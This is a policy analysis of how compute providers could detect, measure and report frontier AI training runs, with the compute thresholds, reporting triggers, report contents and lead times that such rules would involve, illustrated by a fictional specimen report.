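Customers who don't disguise their training runs may be a bigger problem for providers than those who do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become harder to distinguish as they converge. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, because the model has to generate answers (inference) before the developer can reward the good ones and update it. Rahman and Tajdari's list of undisguised training runs covers supervised training, fine-tuning and various ways of dividing a model among chips, but doesn't mention reinforcement learning. Their accuracy figures are therefore much better evidence about pre-training than about post-training.

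### Managed services and whole-cluster leases

How much a provider can measure depends on what it rents out. On a managed cloud service, the provider runs the software underneath the customer's programs, so it can read the chip counters itself. When Rahman and Tajdari consider a cloud customer that wants to hide training, they assume this arrangement, in which the customer controls its own programs but not the host operating system or the hardware.

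A developer that leases a whole cluster may take over the bare machines and install its own operating system. The counter readings then pass through software that the customer controls and could alter. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes hardware-backed classification, which would give more confidence that a reading came from the chip in question. Without such hardware, the provider can learn about the run only from the contract, the electricity supply and, if it still operates them, the network switches. Frontier developers are the customers most likely to want a whole cluster, so the provider may know least about frontier training runs.

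Power measurements could help a provider identify what a customer is running, because the provider can take them outside the customer's machines. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU and made 930 five-second recordings as it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. The clearest sign of training was the step in which the chip updates the model, which involves heavy memory traffic but relatively little power.

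Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48–88% of the time, and an additional rule raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%. With the same slowdown, a frontier developer's 90-day run would take 125 to 293 days. The developer would also have to pay for the extra chip-hours, which would make it more conspicuous in the billing records.

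A single power meter for the building would be far more practical than a probe on each of 100,000 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-class chips draw about 10 megawatts, so 100,000 would draw around 100 megawatts. Training might be identifiable from the rhythm of the power draw, though not from the amount. In each training step, the chips first calculate, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts across the data center while it was training Llama 3.1 405B.

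*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that looks for this cycle, which repeats about once a second, and tracks it as its pace drifts. In five-minute samples, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter must take at least two readings a second, so a provider that logs one average per minute would miss the cycle. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a facility that never trains anything would trigger almost three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the samples from a whole day, which reduced false alarms to about one in a thousand such facilities.

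With this stricter test, the program still caught 87% of runs that used the best disguise found. That disguise varies the amount of work in each training step, which made learning less efficient. In a trial with a very small language model, training with the disguise took 93% more compute to get the same result. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

These detection rates all come from simulated power data, and Kimpson and colleagues had not checked their model of inference against a real facility. The program detects any regular cycle in power draw, so large batches of inference could trigger it. A battery system could hide the cycle by smoothing the building's power draw, and an operator might install one just to protect the electricity grid. Facility metering is promising but still experimental, while a provider could start using chip counters on a managed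 service now.

### One large run or several small ones

A provider can know that a cluster is training models without knowing how many. After 29 days, the hypothetical developer might have put 10<sup>26</sup> operations into one model, or 10<sup>25</sup> into each of ten models trained on 10,000 chips apiece. Both cases use the same number of chip-hours, but in the second the provider's total would overstate the largest run by a factor of ten.

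Network records can separate these cases. Jiang and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud developed LLMPrism to diagnose slow training jobs on a platform where the provider can see which machines a customer rents but not how it uses them. The switches log which chips exchange data, when and how much, but not the content. LLMPrism puts any two chips that communicate into the same group. Some chips communicate only inside their own machine, which the switches don't log, so LLMPrism then merges groups that occupy exactly the same set of machines and counts each resulting group as one job.

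From one minute of records, LLMPrism found 19 training jobs on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, and the researchers confirmed the result with the customers, who were internal to the company. It also reconstructed the timing of individual training steps on a 1,024-GPU job to within 0.3%. This is the most realistic of the tests because it took place on a working commercial platform. But LLMPrism assumes that each group of communicating chips is training a model, so a provider would have to combine it with a classifier. The customers in this test also were not trying to hide anything.

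A provider can't count a customer's training runs from coarse network records, such as the total traffic through each switch. *SAKURAONE* (2026), an analysis of an AI cluster of that name, reports that the cluster's switch counters combined the traffic of all the jobs sharing them, so the researchers couldn't attribute it to any one job. In one case, a smaller job running at the same time inflated the figures for the job they were studying. The cluster's measurements were also 60 seconds apart, which smoothed out the short bursts of traffic within each training step. To count runs, a provider has to log which chips communicate with each other, and many providers may have had no reason to keep such detailed logs for months.

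### What stays hidden

With good enough records, a provider could establish that a named customer has spent 90 days training one model on 100,000 chips. It still wouldn't know whether the model was meant to write software or predict the weather, what data it was trained on, or how capable it was becoming.

This ignorance can matter even for a rule based only on compute. The hypothetical cluster would pass Executive Order 14110's lower threshold for biological models, 10<sup>23</sup> operations, in about 42 minutes. A provider could not tell from power or traffic which of the order's two thresholds applied, so it would have had to rely on what the customer told it.

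Reading the customer's files would show what a run is doing, but contracts generally forbid it, and in the United States the Constitution limits the government's power to demand it. Heim and colleagues suggest that "confidential computing" might offer an alternative. It uses a protected area of the chip to prove a specific fact about a job while keeping everything else secret. A developer could use it to show, for example, that it hadn't trained on a particular dataset. The method would need the developer's cooperation. Nvidia's H100 has the necessary hardware, but in 2024 nobody had fully tested the method for this purpose under commercial conditions.

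## Which runs should trigger a report

A compute provider can count a customer's chip-hours reliably, but a reporting duty also needs a cut-off. Lawmakers have to decide whether the cut-off applies to the hours a customer has ordered, plans to use or has already used. All three options work only if the runs a government most needs to know about are also the largest. That was a fairly safe assumption until about 2024, but developers have since found ways to build better models without larger runs. A cut-off at 10<sup>26</sup> operations would probably have missed most of the leading models released between 2023 and 2025.

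### Four possible triggers

A trigger is the event that makes a report due. The main candidates differ in who has the information to apply them.

| Trigger | Who can apply it | What it wrongly includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contract above a set size | The provider | Chatbot services, experiments and other heavy use | Runs on several smaller orders; in-house clusters |
| Possession of a large cluster | The cluster's owner | Clusters that only serve finished models | Long runs on somewhat smaller clusters |
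| The planned total for a run | The developer | Runs that the developer later cancels | Runs that outgrow the plan; understated plans |
| The total actually reached | The developer exactly, the provider roughly | Several small runs that look like one | Runs that a customer splits between providers |

A contract trigger is the easiest for a provider to apply because it doesn't need to know what the chips are for. At 40% utilisation, 10<sup>26</sup> operations take about 69 million H100-hours, so the provider could report any order of at least that size. Many of those orders would not be for frontier training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Even a frontier developer may not use its order for a frontier run. Epoch AI also concluded from media reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute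 for experiments, rather than for final training runs or serving customers.

Lawmakers could set the contract size in dollars, but the figure would be hard to choose. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, assume a rental price of $1.80 per H100-hour, which they call optimistic. At that price, 69 million hours cost about $125 million. Yet they put the cost of 10<sup>26</sup> operations at $70 million, which implies that each chip works almost twice as fast as the 69-million-hour figure assumes. They also cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a contract just below a fixed dollar limit would buy ten times as much compute after seven years.

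Executive Order 14110 used possession of a large cluster, equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s, as a trigger for reporting. This trigger has the advantage of covering in-house clusters, but a developer with half that many chips could still complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 58 days. A fixed limit also becomes outdated quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (October 2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. To keep pace, the limit would have to rise about sixfold in two years.

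Only the developer knows the planned total for a run. Heim and Koessler expect developers to estimate it carefully because they are committing millions of dollars. But plans change, and a run planned for 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples would pass 10<sup>26</sup> if it continued for three extra days.

A trigger based on the compute a run has actually used doesn't depend on anyone's plans, but the run is well under way by the time it crosses the cut-off. Provider reports are probably best triggered by the contract, with the running total as a backstop so that the government still learns about a customer who starts small and keeps adding chips. A planned total makes more sense as a trigger for developers.

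### The case for counting compute

The argument that large runs deserve attention connects compute to risk in three steps. Models trained with more compute make smaller errors when predicting their data, following regular patterns known as scaling laws. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or they malfunction. Heim and Koessler accept that all three steps are loose and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use it only as a first filter, to decide which models officials should look at more closely.

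The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, prefers to define frontier models by their capabilities. This is reasonable for rules about finished models, but like the capability test in Executive Order 14110, such a definition can't be applied before training starts. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) that capabilities are difficult to test even after training. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, small changes in wording can alter the results, and a failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability.

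A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute without changing its method or model design generally gets a weaker model. A high threshold exempts universities and small companies, which can't afford runs of that size.

Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder the measure, the less a rule should require of the companies it covers. This favours using compute, a crude measure, to trigger early notice. Filing a short notice about a harmless run takes a provider an hour or two, but requiring the customer to get a licence before starting could delay the run by months.

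### Better models from smaller runs

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. The think tank CNAS (2024) forecast that frontier models could use 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute by the late 2020s or early 2030s, and that algorithmic progress would make this equivalent to a million times as much. In that case, a developer would need only 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model that would have taken 10<sup>29</sup> with GPT-4's methods. Heim and Koessler expected such improvements to weaken thresholds gradually, giving regulators time to adjust.

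OpenAI's GPT-5 suggests that the change can be more abrupt. Each earlier generation of GPT used roughly 100 times as much compute as the last. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> operations for pre-training alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025). But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute in total than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, while outperforming it on many useful tasks.

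Epoch AI attributes this to post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers of language models used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement-learning methods then taught models to reason at length before answering, which let developers get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result by cutting pre-training to $20 million and leaving post-training unchanged. The tenfold reduction is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between tests.

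Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times its training compute. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for GPT-4, so most of these models would have used about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> or less. A government that received reports only on runs above a fixed threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would have received none on them. It might have received reports on some larger models that were no better than their rivals.

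This is a strong argument against a 10<sup>26</sup> cut-off but a much weaker one against using compute to decide which runs to report, because the same models were far larger than almost all others being trained. The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would probably have covered many of them.

Epoch AI also expected the dip to be temporary, with GPT-6 probably using more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there appears to be no reliable public estimate of its training compute. The same is true of other closed models from 2026, whose developers don't publish weights or training details. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts Epoch's data up to August 2026 and warns that the figures for recent and undisclosed models are uncertain. Outsiders therefore can't tell how well a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold would match today's frontier, which is a reason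 for a government to want reports.

Developers can also shift compute from training to inference, which is the running of a trained model. A model may give better answers if it reasons for longer, or if it tries a question many times and selects the best attempt. Pistillo and colleagues note that a developer could get an equally capable system this way with less training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing threshold rules all count training compute and that none imposes a duty based on inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. That might help to rank finished models, but when a training run starts, nobody knows how much compute users will later use for each answer. Of the four triggers, only contract size and cluster possession, which are based on hardware, would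 cover a company that puts its compute into inference.

### How many models would count

A lower threshold covers more of the important runs but produces more reports. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will have passed each threshold. It assumes that the total compute used for AI will grow about fourfold a year, that 30–40% of it will go to training, and that this share will be divided among models of different sizes as it was in 2017–2023. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

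| Training compute | By the end of 2026 | By the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10<sup>25</sup> | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10<sup>26</sup> | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10<sup>27</sup> | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020–2023, their ranges contained the true figures. But they built the forecast from the pattern in those same years, which predate the shift to post-training. If developers keep getting more from smaller runs, fewer models will pass 10<sup>26</sup> than Kumar and Manning expect. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 10 models above 10<sup>26</sup> by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2026 figure is close to Kumar and Manning's median of 7 for the end of 2025 but well below their 24 for the end of 2026.

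These numbers are much less of a problem for a government that only receives notices than for a regulator that has to examine every model in depth. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 34 new models above 10<sup>26</sup> in 2028, or about 48 above 10<sup>25</sup>, and some of those would be Chinese models trained without an American provider. Contracts for other work would add to the total, as would runs that never led to a release. A small office could handle even a few hundred notices a year.

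### Three hard cases

Suppose a social network rents a cluster and uses 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model that chooses which videos to show. The contract and the running total would both trigger a report, although the model can't write code or explain chemistry. Executive Order 14110's interim threshold would have covered it too. The same would be true of a weather model trained with that much compute.

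It would be safer for the provider to report a run with the customer's stated purpose, and let officials follow up, than to leave out customers who say their purpose is harmless. The provider can't check the stated purpose from power or traffic readings, and a developer trying to conceal a language model would have good reason to call it a weather model.

*A small model distilled from a frontier model.* In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", often by having it learn from the teacher's answers. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) studies students of up to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. For a 14-billion-parameter model and a trillion tokens, that gives

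$$6 \times (1.4 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{12} = 8.4 \times 10^{22}\ \text{operations}.$$

This is less than a thousandth of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and 1,000 H100s could do it in two and a half days. None of the four triggers would apply. *Scale or Reason?* adds that reinforcement learning usually gives worse results than distillation at this size and costs substantially more. Developers of small models therefore have a good reason to choose distillation, the method that providers are least likely to notice.

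Adding the teacher model's compute to the student's would formally bring the student above the threshold. Epoch AI raises the possibility of counting compute this way for models that learn from a larger model's output, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act counts compute used to generate synthetic data. But the teacher probably ran on another company's chips, so the student's compute provider would have no record of it. The EU can also designate models below its threshold based on their capabilities, as the think tank Third Way notes, but only once there is a model to assess.

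Missing a distilled model's training run matters less if the government already knows about the larger model it learned from. Distillation mostly passes on abilities the larger model already has, so a report on the larger model's run would have warned officials of them. Officials would not have learned from that report who else was about to acquire those abilities. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to become widely available in less than a year, partly through open models that fit on a personal computer. Provider reports can alert the government when a capability first appears, but they are of little use for tracking its spread.

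Suppose a developer trained a base model two years ago with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and now rents 20,000 H100s from a different provider for 60 days of reinforcement learning on it. At the sustained speed assumed earlier, the new run adds about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The model's total is 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, but neither run passes 10<sup>26</sup>, and neither provider can see both. The new cluster is only a fifth of the size at which Executive Order 14110 required a report.

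How much this matters depends on what reinforcement learning can add. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) cites a growing body of work suggesting that the base model's latent abilities largely limit the gains. If so, an old base model would limit how capable the new model could become. GPT-5 suggests this limit may be quite high, since OpenAI surpassed a model with more training compute by concentrating on post-training. Of the three cases, this one is the most likely to hide a frontier model.

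### Adjusting the threshold

One remedy is to tie the threshold to the largest existing model. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which a regulator identifies that model every three months and covers any new model that uses at least a tenth of its compute. They forecast that a median of 14 to 16 models a year would qualify through 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. If the cut-off were about a third, the median would be 6 to 8.

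The wider margin, a tenth rather than a third, is the better choice. In Epoch's illustration of the new post-training methods, the cost of reaching the same performance falls from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of nine. The cheaper model would just qualify for reporting if the threshold were a tenth of the larger model's compute, but would fall far short if it were a third.

A relative threshold has two drawbacks. First, the regulator has to know the size of the largest model, and developers of closed models don't publish this, so the figure would have to come from earlier reports. Second, the threshold rises with the frontier, so a run that officials would have wanted to know about in 2026 might go unreported in 2028. That could be a serious flaw in rules meant to prevent harm, because an older capability doesn't become safe when someone builds a better model. It matters less for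 a reporting duty meant to show what is happening at the frontier.

Some proposals would adjust the threshold for algorithmic progress, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. For example, a law might set the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations "at 2023 efficiency". Pistillo and colleagues object that there is no agreed way to calculate this adjustment. The result depends on which tests are used to measure efficiency, and a provider couldn't calculate it from an invoice.

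Another remedy is to count post-training compute, as the EU does. Heim and Koessler advised against this in 2024 because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and because developers all over the world repeatedly fine-tune the same base models, so measuring each version would be a heavy burden. The first reason is now much weaker. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale up the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, although Epoch didn't expect such growth to last much more than a year.

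The second reason is good for developers but hardly applies to providers, who can't easily distinguish the stages and would count all the operations anyway. Small fine-tuning jobs would fall far below any sensible threshold. California's SB 1047 set a separate threshold for large ones, at 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and $10 million. But according to Pistillo and colleagues, it applied only if the original model was already above the bill's main threshold, so it would not have covered the reinforcement-learning run in the example. A provider rule could avoid this gap by applying the lower threshold to every run, whatever model it starts from.

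Having compute providers do the counting would also avoid a dispute about which operations belong in the total, because a provider bills for all of the computation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends leaving out repeated calculations and branches of training that the developer abandons. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that this would let developers omit substantial parts of their work.

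In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models. Applied to reporting, this could mean that once a company's total spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount, providers would report all its sizeable orders. That would cover long reinforcement-learning runs and experiments that any single-run threshold would miss. It could also cover some distillation, if the developer was large enough.

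A provider doesn't know what its customers spend elsewhere, so the government would have to draw up the list of companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives public estimates of the computing capacity of five top developers, which shows that this is feasible for the best-known companies. The list would be least useful for a company unknown to officials, which might have spent very little before ordering its first large cluster. Providers would still need a contract trigger for customers who weren't on the list.

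## What a report should contain

When a large order or a running total makes a report due, the compute provider can copy many of the answers from the contract and its billing system, but will have to ask the customer for others. When training starts, nobody knows some of the things officials would most like to know, such as what the finished model will be able to do.

### Who knows what

A provider can take the customer's name, the site, the chips, the network and the hours used from its own records. It also knows when the customer gets access. It has to agree to any lease extension or order for more chips, so it learns of these changes immediately.

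The provider has to rely on the customer for other facts, such as who ultimately controls the customer, when it plans to start the run (possibly weeks after it gets the cluster), how much compute it expects to use and what the model is for. The provider can check ownership against company registers, and Egan and Heim expected customers to have the paperwork ready because their banks already ask for it. The provider and the customer each know only part of the security arrangements. For example, the provider knows who can enter its building, but not which of the customer's employees can copy the model's weights.

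Only the developer can describe the training data, the model's test results and the release plans. If the report is due when the developer signs the compute contract, there will be no test results yet, and the release plans may still be tentative.

### Three lists of fields

BIS and Egan and Heim drew up very different lists. The table compares them and shows who is best placed to supply each field.

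| Field | Best source | Cloud proposal, January 2024 | Developer proposal, September 2024 | Egan and Heim, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Provider | Name, address, all business names | The developer reports on itself | Also directors, board and proof of incorporation |
| Controlling owners | Customer, with checks by the provider | Yes | Not listed | Yes, with birth dates and home addresses |
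| Payment and login records | Provider | Yes, including card numbers and login times | No | As possible signs of high risk |
| Site | Provider | No | For large clusters | No |
| Chips | Provider | Type, but not number | Total power of large clusters | Only to apply the threshold |
| Network | Provider | No | Only to apply the threshold | No |
| Start and end | Customer; provider for access dates | Yes | Plans for the next six months | No |
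| Compute | Customer for the plan; provider for use | Estimated total | Whether the run exceeds 10<sup>26</sup> | Running total against the threshold |
| Purpose | Customer | No | In later questions | Brief description |
| Security of weights | Developer | Yes, with four years of breaches | In later questions | Only if safety commitments became mandatory |
| Safety tests | Developer | No | In later questions | No |
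| Changes | Provider for the contract | New runs that qualify; corrections of errors | Every quarter | Changes in contract or use |

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, most of this information would stay in the provider's files unless the customer fitted a high-risk profile.

Under the January 2024 list, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have received the time of every login a foreign customer made to manage its account, but not the number of chips it was renting or the location of the cluster, so officials could not have checked the compute estimate. The list probably favors account details because BIS attached AI reporting to a rule about hackers, who are easier to trace with card numbers and internet addresses.

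BIS also seems to have been undecided about how long the report should be. Its explanation of the proposal describes a short report, identifying the customer and disclosing the run, and invites suggestions for additions. The rule text that follows sets out a considerably longer one. It provides for corrections only when a report was inaccurate when filed. If a customer honestly planned to train for 90 days and then continued for 120, the original estimate would have been accurate when filed, so the provider would have had nothing to correct. The proposal didn't include a closing report at the end of a run. BIS could have asked for more information, but it would have needed a reason to ask.

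### Units and uncertainty

Two providers could report computing speeds for the same cluster that differ by a factor of four. Chips mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a third, which one provider might count as one operation and another as two. Chip makers also advertise speeds that assume "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and can double the advertised speed. In its September 2024 Federal Register proposal, BIS counted a multiplication and addition as two operations and excluded sparsity. Any reporting form would need the same instructions and a field for the number format.

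Counts of different chips aren't directly comparable either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts them into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. The November 2026 export rule implies that 334 B200s match about 758 H100s, so a cluster of 44,000 B200s would roughly match the 100,000-chip example. H100-equivalents are a convenient unit for capacity, but the form should also ask for the chip model, the number of chips and the hours, so that an agency can redo the calculation if it disagrees with the provider's assumptions.

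The provider should give its compute estimate as a range and explain how it made the estimate. Epoch AI's public database of large models labels a figure "confident" if it should be within a factor of three of the true value, "likely" if within a factor of 10 and "speculative" if within a factor of 30. A provider that knows the chips and hours but has to assume the utilisation and number format could usually meet the "confident" standard.

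### A specimen report

Suppose a fictional company, Larch Models, signs a contract on January 11 to use 100,000 H100-class chips for 90 days from March 1. The contract is for a managed service, so the provider can read the chip counters. The provider has 15 days to file each report.

| Field | Initial notice, January 25 | Update, April 20 | Closing report, July 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | New contract, January 11 | 30-day extension, April 16 | End of training, June 18 |
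| Customer | Larch Models Inc., Delaware | No change | No change |
| Controlling owners, from the customer | Founder, 40% | Founder, 32%; foreign investor, 26% | No change |
| Site | One data center in Texas | No change | No change |
| Chips | 100,000 H100-class | No change | No change |
| Network | One high-speed network | One job across all chips | One job across all chips |
| Access | March 1 to May 29 | March 1 to June 28 | No change |
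| Chip-hours | 216 million ordered | 120 million used; 288 million ordered | 264 million used for training |
| Compute | 2.3–6.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> expected | 1.6–1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> used; 3.9–4.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> expected | 3.6–4.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> used |
| Basis for the range | Assumed 30–50% utilisation at 16-bit, or 30–40% at 8-bit | Counters: 16-bit, 38–42% utilisation | Same counters |
| Date of passing 10<sup>26</sup> | March 15 to April 8 | March 28 to 31 | No change |
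| Purpose, from the customer | General-purpose language model | No change | No change |
| Security | Guards and entry logs at the site | No change | No known break-in at the site |
| Unknown to the provider | Training data, test results, release plans | Same | Same, and whether the model is finished |

The update is much more precise than the initial notice because the provider has replaced its assumptions with measurements. If Larch had leased bare machines, the provider would have had no counters it could trust, and the closing estimate would have been 2.9–7.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>. That range still shows a frontier-scale run, but it is too wide to compare Larch reliably with its competitors.

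The specimen also includes a change of ownership. BIS's cloud proposal would have treated anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer, or substantially controlled it, as a beneficial owner, so the new investor just qualifies. The provider might not learn of the change unless the contract requires Larch to report it. A sensible list of material changes would include a new controlling owner, a large increase in chips, a much later end date, and a switch between training and other work. A provider shouldn't have to file an update whenever a few hundred chips fail.

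Updates also matter for customers who start small. Egan and Heim suggested that providers set internal warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. With a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, Larch's cluster would set off these warnings after about 14 and 23 days. The warnings are unnecessary for a customer whose contract has already triggered a report, but for one that adds a few thousand chips at a time, they would give the provider time to collect the ownership documents before a report is due.

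The closing report would show whether the expected run took place. Without one, officials could keep counting a contract for 100,000 chips as a training run even if the chips were used to serve a chatbot. In the specimen, training lasted 110 of the 120 days, but the provider can't tell whether Larch finished early, gave up or moved the model to another cluster for post-training.

### Short or long

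A short report like the specimen consists almost entirely of facts the provider can check. But after three filings, the government would have only Larch's word that the model was a language model, and would know nothing about its abilities. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, thought it unclear whether even the longer list in the cloud proposal would allow officials to identify risks or decide what to do about them.

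Asking the provider for more wouldn't necessarily produce better information. Allison and Triolo expected that cloud companies would need new procedures to find out how customers train and test their models and whether hackers have breached them, and would depend on the customers for the answers. But the cloud proposal required providers to certify every report as "true, correct, and complete". The maximum civil penalty for a violation was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. At $1.80 per chip-hour, Larch's original contract is worth about $390 million, so a false report could in theory have cost the provider nearly $780 million. Its lawyers would probably have answered any question about Larch's internal security as vaguely as possible. A form that marks which answers come from the customer would let the provider certify that it had passed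 them on accurately, without vouching for them.

A long report would also require the developer to share secrets with its cloud provider. To complete the security fields, Larch would have to tell the provider how it protects its model weights and when someone last gained unauthorised access to them. If it rented from Google or Microsoft, it would be giving this information to a competitor. The short report also contains commercially valuable facts, such as the start date and cluster size, but the provider already knows those.

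After its January 2024 survey of developers, BIS called the information it had sought "vital" for ensuring that models are safe and reliable and can withstand cyberattacks, according to FedScoop's *Commerce proposes new requirements for AI developers, cloud providers*. That is a good argument for asking developers about their models, but not for adding the same questions to compute providers' reports, because providers can't supply that information.

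The better choice is a short provider report, followed by questions to whoever knows the answers. BIS's September 2024 proposal for developers used the same two stages. The main objection is delay. The cloud proposal gave providers 15 days to answer follow-up questions, and the developer proposal gave developers 30, with another 14 to complete an inadequate answer. If BIS sent questions to Larch on the first day of Larch's original 90-day run, the answers might not arrive until a third of the run was over.

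This delay is another reason to include the customer's stated purpose in the first notice. Officials can use it to choose their first questions, even though nobody has verified it.

Allison and Triolo also describe a system with even less provider reporting. Developers would report to their national governments, and cloud companies would only confirm that they had done so. This was partly a response to concerns abroad, where a group of French experts had warned President Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets. The system would keep the most sensitive details away from cloud companies and still expose a developer that had filed nothing. But a confirmation wouldn't reveal that a developer had reported 20,000 chips while renting 100,000. The short report could instead include the reference number of the developer's notice and the provider's independent chip count.

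### What reporting would cost

BIS estimated that processing reports from foreign resellers and about foreign customers' training runs would take a cloud provider between a day and a week of one manager's time each year. It estimated that the developer proposal would take 5,000 hours a year in total, and it thought then that no more than 15 companies met the thresholds. That is an average of at least 333 hours per company, or more than eight working weeks. The comparison is rough because the two estimates cover different companies and duties, but it suggests that answering detailed questions about safety and security takes many times longer than filing basic facts about a run.

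The cost estimate for providers covers only paperwork. The later filings in the specimen also require reading chip counters and recording for months which chips communicate with each other, and the estimate leaves out those costs. A provider that doesn't already collect these records could reasonably file the wider range instead.

American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022, according to a figure cited by Egan and Heim. Frontier reporting would involve far fewer customers than those rules do. Projections by Epoch AI imply roughly 57 new notable models a year above 10<sup>26</sup> operations from 2027 through 2029. At three filings each, the whole industry would submit about 170 reports a year, plus those for unreleased models and other large orders. The identity checks in BIS's cloud proposal would have been a much bigger burden. BIS estimated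 that they would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, a wide range because the checks also applied to resellers.

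## How much warning a report gives

In the specimen report, the fictional company Larch Models signs its contract in January, and the provider's first notice reaches the government five weeks before training begins. How much warning that gives also depends on how long Larch then takes to train, test and release the model. Lead time counts the days between the government's receipt of a report and the model's release:

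$$L = R - E - D$$

*R* is the release date, *E* is the date of the event that triggers the report, and *D* is the delay between that event and the report's arrival. Lawmakers choose the trigger and set the maximum delay. The developer chooses the release date, which may still be tentative when the report arrives, so officials can calculate the exact lead time only after the release.

### The example with dates

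Larch signs on January 11, starts training on March 1 and finishes on June 18. At 40% utilisation its 100,000 chips pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations on March 29. Suppose that Larch then spends 90 days on post-training and testing and releases the model on September 16, which is 248 days after the contract. If the provider takes the full 15 days to report the contract, the lead time is

$$248 - 15 = 233\ \text{days}.$$

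The table repeats the calculation for the other triggers, using deadlines from the two US proposals of 2024. It is only an illustration, because neither proposal used all four triggers and BIS's cloud proposal wouldn't have covered an American customer like Larch.

| Trigger | Date | Lead time with a 15-day deadline | With 30 days, through a foreign reseller | With a report on the next quarterly date |
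|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | January 11 | 233 days | 218 days | 244 days |
| Start of training | March 1 | 184 days | 169 days | 154 days |
| Passing 10<sup>26</sup> operations | March 29 | 156 days | 141 days | 154 days |
| End of training | June 18 | 75 days | 60 days | 63 days |

The choice of trigger affects how much warning a government gets far more than the deadline does. A report triggered by the end of training gives 158 fewer days of warning than one triggered by the contract, while extending the deadline from 15 to 30 days reduces the warning by only another 15 days.

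Quarterly reporting gives less consistent warning. Larch happens to sign four days before a filing date. If it had settled its plans on January 16 instead, the lead time would have fallen from 244 days to 154. The quarterly schedule has one advantage for in-house clusters, because the September 2024 proposal in the Federal Register would also have required companies to report very large clusters they planned to acquire within six months. BIS could therefore have learned of a cluster well before its owner switched it on.

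### How long developers have taken

The 90 days between the end of training and release is an assumption, and real gaps have varied a lot. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 by August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023. A report at the end of training, with a 15-day deadline, would have given a government 180 to 210 days of warning. (A 10<sup>26</sup> threshold would have produced no report, since GPT-4 probably used about a fifth of that.)

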